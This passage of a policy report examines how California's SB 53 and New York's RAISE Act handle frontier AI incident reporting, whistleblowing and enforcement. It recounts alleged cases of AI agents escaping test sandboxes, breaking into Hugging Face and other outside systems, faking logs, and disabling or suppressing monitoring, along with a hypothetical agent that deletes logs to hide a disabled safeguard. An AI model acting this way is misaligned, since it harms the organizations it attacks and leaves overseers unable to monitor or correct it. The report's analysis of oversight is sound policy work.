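### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of an SB 53 violation, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accusation was unrelated to incident reports.

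The claim relied on the rule that a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework. OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be, and the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developer did not intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

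OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to pursue a task independently over a long period. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that capacity. The dispute was therefore mainly about how to interpret OpenAI's own framework.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for such a violation, and it is unclear whether he took up the claim. Bauer-Kahan's remark six months later suggests that no authority had publicly resolved it by August. This report therefore treats the accusation, which OpenAI disputed, as unproven.

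Although the dispute is unresolved, it shows that outsiders can use the frameworks developers publish to check their compliance. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with what the company published about the new model, so it needed no leaked document or access to Cal OES's portal. Nobody outside a company can make a similar comparison for an unreported incident. A developer can also protect itself from this kind of check by writing a vaguer framework, which is harder to violate.

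Companies write and interpret their own frameworks, so someone else needs to check the result. CalMatters reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require independent verification of the frameworks. He also asked how the state could extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

### Where insiders took their concerns

Whistleblowing is harder to measure than incident reporting. Disclosures to the attorney general are confidential, and arbitration can keep a retaliation claim private, so complaints under SB 53 could exist without the public knowing. The attorney general's first annual report, due in January, only has to count some of them.

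The publicly known warnings were made outside these channels. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February, and another Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September over the technology's risks, warning that it could "kill all humans". CalMatters reports that former colleagues quickly agreed with him. A former OpenAI employee argued to Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

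Most of these messages were unsuited to SB 53's protected, confidential route, so the choice to speak in public doesn't necessarily show distrust of it. A general warning about where the industry is heading may not reveal a specific danger from one developer or a violation of the act. The letter's signatories wanted a slowdown across several companies, which the attorney general has no power to grant under SB 53.

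Publicity was also fast. Newsom issued his order on 18 September, the same month the Anthropic researcher resigned, and CalMatters describes the order as a response to growing public alarm. The resignation was only one cause of that alarm, since the break-ins had been in the news for weeks. A confidential disclosure to the attorney general could also have reached the governor, but only if officials had passed it on.

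Public warnings are a poor substitute for protected disclosures when the state needs particular facts. Officials may learn from a resignation letter that a researcher is frightened, but not which test went wrong, what the logs showed or which safeguards failed. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records about the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI "to little avail". An employee with access to the logs could have given the attorney general such details.

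The stronger evidence of a gap is therefore the delay before the public learned of particular events, such as the irregular activity at OpenAI in May. Some people inside the company must have known about it long before the public did. It is not known whether any of them told the attorney general, and many of them might not have been protected by SB 53 if they had.

### New York's request for complaints

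In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an industry-wide alert asking workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. She cited cybersecurity, economic and wider safety risks, according to Mondaq's legal summary of the alert.

The RAISE Act could not yet support her request, so James pointed to three existing sources of power:

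- New York's SHIELD Act requires companies that hold New Yorkers' personal data to take reasonable steps to protect it.
- The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over hacking and other unauthorized access.
- Her office has general civil authority to protect New Yorkers' privacy and to act against violations of law.

None of these fits the events of 2026 perfectly. The SHIELD Act would help against a developer that stored customers' data carelessly, but a model that breaks into someone else's computers does not necessarily expose data its developer holds. The federal hacking law comes closer, but it is aimed mainly at people who gain access intentionally, and a company could argue that it never meant its agents to attack anyone. The general authority is the most flexible, but it requires James to identify a violation of law or a threat to privacy.

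These laws also give New York's attorney general no right to a report merely because a model has escaped a sandbox or deceived its developer. Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January, she depends on people volunteering what they know. After that, she will be able to sue a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, and an insider's tip could supply the evidence that the incident took place.

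Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives people who work in the state good protection if they answer the alert. Workers in San Francisco have less certain protection, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not mention officials of other states. They might be able to rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting illegal conduct, but they would be safer also sending the complaint to California's attorney general.

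A Mondaq article predicts that the alert will bring more complaints. It advises companies to review their internal reporting channels, train managers not to retaliate and consider whether they need to preserve documents. If companies follow that advice, the alert will have had some effect, whether or not anyone learns how many people used the portal.

### How little a lack of reports would prove

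If Cal OES reveals in January that it received no incident reports in 2026, we could conclude little about compliance from that, as a simple calculation shows. The figures are illustrative, not data on actual incidents.

If reportable events happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a year across all developers, the probability of a year with none is e^(−λ). Because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, λ might be as low as 0.1, an average of one event every ten years. The probability of a year with no events is then about 0.90.

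If every developer obeys the law, the probability that Cal OES will receive no reports is 0.90. If every developer ignores it, the probability is 1. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should therefore raise the probability that developers were ignoring the law only from 50% to about 52% after learning that there had been no reports.

The result depends heavily on how often reportable events occur, as the table shows. The last column again starts from a 50% chance of perfect compliance and a 50% chance of complete disregard.

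| Expected reportable events in a year | Chance of no reports if every developer obeys | Chance that developers are ignoring the law, given no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 62% |
| 1 | 37% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

The deception clause makes it debatable which row is right. If OpenAI's agents met the clause's test when they faked their logs, 2026 had at least one reportable event, and the lack of a report would suggest a missed duty. The lower rate could still be right if the incident did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The calculation also omits the most plausible case between its two extremes, in which companies take the law seriously but read it narrowly whenever it is unclear.

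A wider reporting trigger would make an absence of reports far more informative. In a lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to roughly 80 loss-of-control events. If SB 53 had required a report of each one, whether or not anyone was hurt, a fully compliant company would have filed about 80 reports. Even a company with only a 5% chance of reporting each event would have had less than a 2% chance of filing none (0.95^80 ≈ 0.017).

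That conclusion holds only if the allegation is true, every event meets the wider definition, and every reporting deadline has passed since SB 53 took effect. Its weakest assumption is that each decision to report is separate. A company's lawyers might decide that none of the events qualified, which would stop all 80 reports at once. The lack of reports would then reflect a disputed reading of the law, which the attorney general could challenge in court, and not necessarily a habit of concealment.

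The argument also works with a number smaller than 80. Six intrusions into outside systems are already public: the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three cases, Meta's, and the hijacking of the German website. If companies had a duty to report unauthorized access to other people's systems, and a 50% chance of reporting each of these six, there would be only about a 1.6% chance that they reported none.

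## Can the offices that receive the reports act on them?

An incident report is useful only if someone can understand it and act on it. Cal OES can read a report and pass it to other officials, but SB 53 does not let it demand more evidence or tell a developer what to do. New York's DFS office will be able to write rules and charge developers for its costs, but it must leave most penalties to the attorney general.

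### Who reads California's reports

In California, Cal OES runs a single secure online portal, through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, for developers' incident reports, tips from the public and large developers' summaries of risks from internal use of their models. Cal OES does not state on the portal's web page who reads these submissions or how those readers decide which are urgent.

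The center mainly works on computer security. The page that links to the portal also offers California public bodies free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which governments share information about cyber threats. Staff with that background should understand an event like the Hugging Face incident. They may find it harder to judge whether a model has deceived its developer, or whether a company has properly assessed the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 also sets no particular standards for developers' safety disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, so reviewers have no official criteria for judging them.

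Cal OES has recruited at least one AI policy researcher. Michael Chen helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53 while at the University of Oxford and has since joined Cal OES, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' author list. The list does not include his job, so it is unclear whether he handles reports.

The number of staff the office needs depends on what developers must send. Suppose five large developers each send four risk summaries a year, and an analyst needs a week to study each one and ask questions. The 20 summaries would take about 100 working days, so one person could handle them and still have time for the occasional incident report.

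A wider reporting duty would greatly increase this workload. If each of the five companies reported 80 loss-of-control events a year, roughly the number that California alleges OpenAI has admitted to, and each report took two days to examine, the office would need another 800 working days a year. The total would be 900 days, enough work for about four full-time analysts. Four salaries are a small expense for California, but widening the duty without funding the analysts would create a backlog.

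SB 53 does not charge developers for this work, so Cal OES has to find the money in the state budget or take staff from other duties. Newsom's expert advisers proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but CalMatters reports that the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to Cal OES.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

In the earlier hypothetical case, an AI agent disabled a safeguard and deleted log entries to hide this from its developer. A Cal OES analyst who received the four required items would also want to know whether the agent is still running, whether other copies of the model behave the same way and whether customers already have access to it. The developer does not have to include any of this in its report.

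The analyst can ask the company questions, and a company that wants good relations with the state will probably answer. If it refuses, Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand documents, question engineers or inspect the company's systems. The office also cannot order the company to restore the safeguard or delay the model's release.

But Cal OES can pass the report to other parts of government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* anticipated this reliance on other agencies, arguing that a reporting system "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools" (quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). For example, if a model breaks into a hospital's computers, federal investigators already have powers to deal with hacking, but they need a prompt and detailed warning.

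The argument is weaker for the agent in the example, which has deceived its developer but has not attacked anyone. There may be no crime to investigate, so an agency that receives the report might be as powerless as Cal OES. SB 53 also lets officials decide whether to share a report and sets no deadline for reviewing one.

Cal OES might still use what it learns to warn possible victims. It could alert the public bodies in its threat-sharing network to a new method of attack without naming the company that reported it. The warning would help only if the developer had described the method in its report, which may be only a few sentences long.

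Cal OES can change the reporting rules only by accepting a federal standard. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers that follow an accepted standard need not report to Cal OES. Using this power would therefore reduce the reports the office receives.

Newsom's advisers proposed to fill some of these gaps. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes their recommendations that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters reports that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The proposal suggests that the state does not clearly have such a power already.

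It is also unclear whether Cal OES would exercise it. In his September order, Newsom told California's Government Operations Agency to convene the experts and only to consult Cal OES, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He also told the Government Operations Agency to speed up the state's two new laws on AI auditors. California may therefore build its expertise in checking AI companies outside the office that receives their reports.

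### The attorney general and the Department of Technology

Unlike Cal OES, California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation and sue for penalties. His office also receives the disclosures that SB 53 protects. An evaluator might tell him that her employer hid a reportable incident, but he would need to find out from Cal OES whether the company had filed a report. SB 53 sets up no regular procedure for comparing what the two offices receive. Officials can still call each other, but a routine check would be more reliable, especially when a company has failed to send a risk summary and nobody has complained.

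In the autumn of 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the new staff as help with enforcing a series of AI laws. These include rules on companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated images, and the data that companies use to train models. The staff will therefore have to divide their time, and companion chatbots are likely to produce many more complaints than frontier models.

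Investigators with technical skills could examine logs and test a company's explanation, but they would do less to uncover violations in the first place. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". On this account, enforcement has to start from a press report, a tip or the attorney general's own suspicion. By contrast, Illinois's frontier AI law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

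California's Department of Technology reviews each year who should be subject to SB 53, but it does not receive incident reports or enforce the law. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the result of the review as guidance to the Legislature, so the department cannot change the computing or revenue thresholds itself.

The department's review could still matter a good deal, because Anthropic says one of the Claude models that broke into outside organizations was not a frontier model. The department might recommend lowering the computing threshold so that the law covers such models. But the mandatory reports will not contain the evidence for this change, since they concern only models above the current threshold. The department would have to rely on public disclosures, research and any voluntary reports about less powerful models that Cal OES passes on.

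The Assembly also has its own program, Outcomes Review, in which members study how existing laws are working. Its October hearing on SB 53 was the first in a series of reviews planned for 2027. According to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas' *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026), the program is now permanent and part of the Assembly's policy research office. Legislators can use the review to ask Cal OES for unpublished figures, and a new governor cannot end the program because it belongs to the Assembly.

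### New York's office inside a financial supervisor

New York's new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Hochul wants it to become a central authority on digital safety, starting with frontier developers, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. A broad remit may help the office survive changes of government and attract staff, but it could also divert those staff from frontier models when voters are more worried about children's use of social media.

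The office will start with a register of the companies it oversees, which California lacks. In its disclosure statement, each large frontier developer must give every name it does business under, its main address and the addresses of its New York offices. A privately held developer must also identify everyone who has beneficially owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. With this list, officials can see at once which developers have failed to send a risk summary, whereas Cal OES has to work out for itself which companies should be sending one. The ownership details could also show that one investor holds large stakes in several competing developers.

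The DFS office's daily penalties for failing to register would total $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. The more serious threat is a lawsuit from the attorney general.

Developers will pay for the office through yearly assessments. *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua, reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the act, covering computer systems and a compliance team. That figure is second-hand and would need checking against the budget. If the state recovered the whole sum in one year from five developers in equal shares, each would pay about $2.1 million, roughly twice the maximum penalty for a first violation but only 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that could qualify.

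The office's power to make rules could matter most. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency", including information that a developer must provide after a critical safety incident. Such a rule could require the developer to explain what caused the incident, describe its response and preserve the logs.

The office's power to require reports of near misses is less certain. The law's wording is broad, and it mentions information after an incident only as an example of what the office may require. A rule on sandbox escapes or thefts of model weights would plainly serve safety and transparency. But a company could argue that New York's legislators deliberately replaced a wider definition of reportable incidents with California's narrower one, and that an agency may not undo their choice by regulation. The office would have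 a better chance in court if it left the definition alone and created a separate, periodic report on near misses.

Like Cal OES, the office appears to have no power under its new law to stop a model's release. When Hochul introduced its first employee, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a kill switch, which suggests she did not think the state already had one.

### What financial supervision adds

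New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. On its cybersecurity page, the department describes lessons from investigating hundreds of these incidents. Its staff therefore know what a company can find out in three days, how initial reports change and which questions to ask next. California's cybersecurity center also has experience with attacks, but it does not supervise the companies that report to it.

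The comparison with banks has limits. The companies covered by the department's cybersecurity rules operate under a license, charter or similar authorization, so the department can threaten their right to do business. Frontier developers only have to register. Banks also report attacks on their own systems, while an AI developer may have to explain why its model attacked someone else. When Hochul signed the act, the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, pointed to the department's rules on how financial companies adopt AI, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Those rules cover companies that use AI, and judging how a developer trains and contains a new model is different work.

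The department can, however, use what it learns about frontier models in its older job of supervising banks and insurers. In September 2026 it told them that the launch of powerful new AI models could be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. From January, the department might find out from an incident report that a model has learned to hide a particular kind of attack. It could then ask banks to test their defenses against that attack, without revealing which developer had filed the report. Its existing powers over banks would let it act on the warning even if it could do nothing about the model.

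### New York's preparations by December 2026

On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that he will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act as deputy director. Hochul did not name a director at the time. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), existing department staff are helping to set up the office, and more hires will follow.

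The registration portal was open by mid-November, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state may take action against those that don't, but The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how. It is unclear how many companies had registered by early December, or whether the office had begun drafting regulations.

Officials have at least set a timetable for the internal-use risk summaries. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes guidance that makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. The summary for the first quarter in which the act applies would be due by 30 April 2027. A shared deadline makes a missing summary easy to spot. California's three-month intervals need not follow the calendar, so deadlines there may differ between companies.

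New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes it as a team to police the new law. Like Bonta's investigators, the unit will depend on another office, since the DFS office receives the filings. The connection is a little stronger in New York, where the DFS office must at least consider sending each incident report to the attorney general.

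The state is also seeking technical expertise outside the department. Hochul has established the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the center will help the DFS office review developers' safety frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the center plans to have 80 researchers, who will test AI systems independently. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of its chairs, said it could work on preventing agents from escaping their sandboxes.

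Eighty researchers would be far more than either state office is likely to employ for this work. But the announcements mention no right of access to unreleased models. Without that right, the researchers can test only models that companies have released or choose to share. They might not be able to test an internal prototype like the one among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### An emergency agency or a supervisor

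The table compares the two receiving offices on the five parts of state capacity. New York's column describes powers and plans that nobody has yet tested in practice.

| | Cal OES, California | DFS office, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Incident reports, risk summaries and public tips; no general power to require more | The same, plus a register of large developers and their owners; may add requirements by regulation |
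| Staff and expertise | Cybersecurity center; at least one recruit from AI policy research | Deputy director, existing department staff and planned hires; support from the Binghamton center |
| Money | No charge on developers under SB 53 | Assessments on large developers; a reported $10.4 million in the state budget |
| Legal powers | May share incident reports and accept a federal standard; cannot impose penalties | May make rules, share reports and summaries, and impose penalties for failures in disclosure statements |
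| Routines | Yearly incident report from 2027 | Quarterly deadlines for summaries, registration renewals, and a yearly report with recommended changes from 2028 |

The case for an emergency agency is that it already works with the police, local governments and other services that would have to respond to a disaster. If an AI agent were attacking water companies across California, Cal OES would be a sensible agency to coordinate the response. It also doesn't supervise an industry, so it has less reason than a regulator to protect its relations with AI companies.

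Yet the ordinary incident report is poorly suited to an emergency, since the most urgent warnings go to other authorities under the 24-hour rule. The remaining work is slower and includes comparing incidents at different companies, finding a shared weakness and checking months later that developers have fixed it. A supervisor does this kind of work every day, so New York's design fits the ordinary report better.

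Only a handful of developers will fund the DFS office that oversees them, and they may expect a say in how it spends their money. Independent auditors may face a similar problem. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

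New York's developers will have less influence over the office they fund than clients have over an auditor, because the law requires them to pay the assessment and they cannot switch to another regulator. Legislators can cut a yearly appropriation when the budget is tight or when a company lobbies them. The assessment is probably the safer source of money for a small technical office. The office should still publish its yearly accounts, so that outsiders can check whether it is spending enough on people who understand the models.

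California could gain most of these advantages without moving its portal. The Legislature could leave Cal OES to receive urgent reports and give another agency the power to ask follow-up questions and write rules, funding that work with a similar assessment. The Government Operations Agency would be an obvious candidate, given its work on auditors. Each office might assume the other was following up on a report, so the law would have to say which one was responsible.

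### The Carnegie study on triage

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote their study to guide officials implementing laws like SB 53. They expect California's first decisions, including how it sorts incident information by urgency and importance, to shape how it manages AI risk for years. They want the state to have fuller information on serious incidents and to build up the organizations that can test models independently.

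Triage and sufficient information depend on each other. Suppose two developers each report that a model switched off its monitoring during a programming task and deleted the records. At one company the model could change only a folder of test files, while at the other it could control the computers that train the next model. The second case is far more urgent, but short and plain statements might make the two look the same. To rank them, officials would need to know what each model could access, whether it was still running and whether it had done anything similar before.

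Cal OES could add those questions to its form now as optional items, and a careful company would answer them. Only the Legislature could require answers in California, but New York's DFS office could try to require them by regulation. A standard set of questions would also make the yearly reports more useful, because officials could report, without identifying any company, how many models had escaped monitoring.

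Independent testers matter because neither office is likely to have the staff or computing power to repeat a developer's experiments. Newsom's advisers suggested the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. That would reduce the pressure Saurous described and give officials someone to send when a report seemed incomplete.

Several people who worked on the Carnegie study have since changed jobs. Chen moved to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Carnegie Endowment for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. According to the author list, all three finished their work on the study before moving. The study's call for fuller incident reporting, which would give companies more to disclose and explain, is some evidence that those who later joined developers did not go easy on the industry.

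Few people understand both frontier models and government, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it is supposed to check. From this group, one such person joined Cal OES and one joined each of the two developers. A state office can seldom match a developer's pay, so outside research centers and shared staff are more attractive than they would be if there were more experts.

### Whether small offices learn by doing

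Supporters of the laws expect the offices to improve with practice. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said at its signing that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action". On this view, it does not matter much that the first reports will be few and short, because officials will learn which questions they should have asked and legislators will amend the law.

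Critics think that confidential reports to an office without powers will change nothing. In their view, a company files four items, an official stores them, and outsiders cannot demand more because they cannot read them. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". California officials learned of 2026's known break-ins from public announcements, which gives the critics some support.

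An office that receives reports can be useful without its own power to stop a model. An early report could lead the attorney general to investigate or prompt a warning to hospitals and banks. In either case, the office would have to recognize that the report is important and send it to the right people quickly, which depends more on skilled staff and clear procedures than on new legal powers.

After investigating hundreds of cybersecurity incidents, New York's financial regulator, DFS, concluded that companies could do far more to protect themselves, and it tightened its rules from November 2023. It could do this because it had the power both to investigate and to change the rules. The DFS office will have at least the power to change the rules for frontier AI. Cal OES can also learn from the reports it receives, but it must persuade the Legislature to act before it can require developers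 to answer any further questions.

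## How much of what states did in 2026 rested on these laws?

On 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under California law much older than SB 53. By then Governor Newsom had ordered a review of SB 53, and legislators had promised a package of new bills. State actions like these can draw on SB 53 by using information reported through its channels, seeking its penalties, borrowing its definitions or relying on the offices it gave duties to. An action that did none of these would probably have happened without the law.

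### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's case grew out of an investigation into the July attack and other security incidents involving OpenAI. He served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October.

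California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He says the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with its models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them it tested models under strict control and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. No court has tested these allegations.

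Besides Hugging Face, Bonta's complaint lists attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It also alleges that groups of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that in one case, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

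Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a public statement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been serious intrusions, while in others an agent may only have reached a website it was not supposed to visit.

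Bonta says he can't settle that question because OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only general descriptions of selected incidents.

OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company has also published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,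 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's point about other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, including by installing monitoring systems and securing its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants it to restore any money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

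Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the case, when each side must hand over evidence, might give "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

### Why Bonta may have chosen older law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the opening paragraphs, and press accounts of the two claims do not mention it. A later paragraph may still cite it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can treat the violation of another statute as an unlawful practice, so a violation of SB 53 could support the claim under that law.

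Bonta could have sought penalties under SB 53 by alleging that OpenAI failed to report an incident, made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or broke its published safety framework, but each would have been hard to prove. A claim that OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face attack would have contradicted Cal OES, which had told legislators that OpenAI did not meet SB 53's threshold. A claim over false statements would have had to concern catastrophic risk, whereas the Unfair Competition Law also covers more general assurances about testing.

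A claim based on the framework looks more promising, since Bonta already alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. But he refers to internal policies, which may include commitments that OpenAI never put in its published framework. The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how easily a company can argue about what its framework means.

One event in the complaint may fall within SB 53's reporting duty. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October discovering that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents' behavior fell under SB 53's deception clause, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to tell Cal OES. It may have done so confidentially, and there is no public sign that Bonta has accused it of missing the deadline.

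The choice of law also affects the possible penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the $2,500 that Bonta seeks from each defendant. If the court counted exactly 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum for one SB 53 violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. Even so, the small penalties suggest that Bonta cares more about getting court-ordered changes and the return of profits, which SB 53's penalty clause does not offer.

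The public nuisance claim could also fail. According to IBTimes UK, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into particular organizations and that the danger to everyone else is hypothetical. A judge might accept that argument and still find that OpenAI misled people.

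Other plaintiffs have used similar laws against AI companies. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and asked the court to end a public nuisance. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially minors, but it shows that a state can bring consumer protection and public nuisance claims together without relying on a frontier AI law.

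Four advocacy groups brought a similar case in California in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They could not have sought penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can do so.

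SB 53 may have helped Bonta indirectly. He planned to hire technical staff in 2025, which Cease and colleagues linked to laws including SB 53, but it is unclear whether those staff worked on this case. The Los Angeles Times reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53's whistleblower chapter could protect OpenAI safety staff who respond, if their information concerns a danger or violation that the chapter covers.

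Either way, the state got the figure of 80 incidents because the attorney general's office questioned the company. SB 53 had been in force for ten months, but there is no sign that its reporting duty had given the state a similar count.

### The Governor's order of 18 September

Newsom's order relied on SB 53 much more directly. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he described SB 53 as setting baseline requirements for safe AI and told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to existing law by 16 November. The agency had to consult Cal OES and national experts and consider at least four proposals:

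- placing independent verification organizations inside every large frontier developer's laboratories to carry out regular audits;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

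The proposals on verification and incident reporting build directly on SB 53, which created the filing requirements and defined the incidents developers must report. The proposal for auditors inside laboratories uses SB 53's category of large frontier developers. The kill switch instead comes from SB 1047, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

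The order does not show that SB 53 gave Newsom any of the information that prompted it. He cited "revelations" that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and that agents had hacked companies, sometimes undetected for months. He also mentioned company leaders' calls for stricter regulation. Officials could have learned all of this from public announcements and the press.

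The definition Newsom asked for was also based on events that had already come to light, as it was meant to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". It would have included the summer's break-ins, but it could miss a new kind of danger that nobody has disclosed.

### The November recommendations

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give Cal OES a larger role. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, reports that state officials could order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger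 had passed.

Cal OES would investigate after each order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. SB 53 gave the office a portal for reports but no general power to investigate them. The proposal therefore fits the idea that a modest law can lead to stronger powers, although legislators have not yet acted on it.

The shorter reporting deadline and wider whistleblower protections would amend SB 53. Other recommendations have no clear basis in the law. For example, CalMatters reports that the experts want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the government to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI.

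### The bills promised for 2027

At the Assembly's October hearing, formally a review of SB 53, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised that legislators would put forward a package of bills "as soon as we are back in session", Leathley reports. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has also pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

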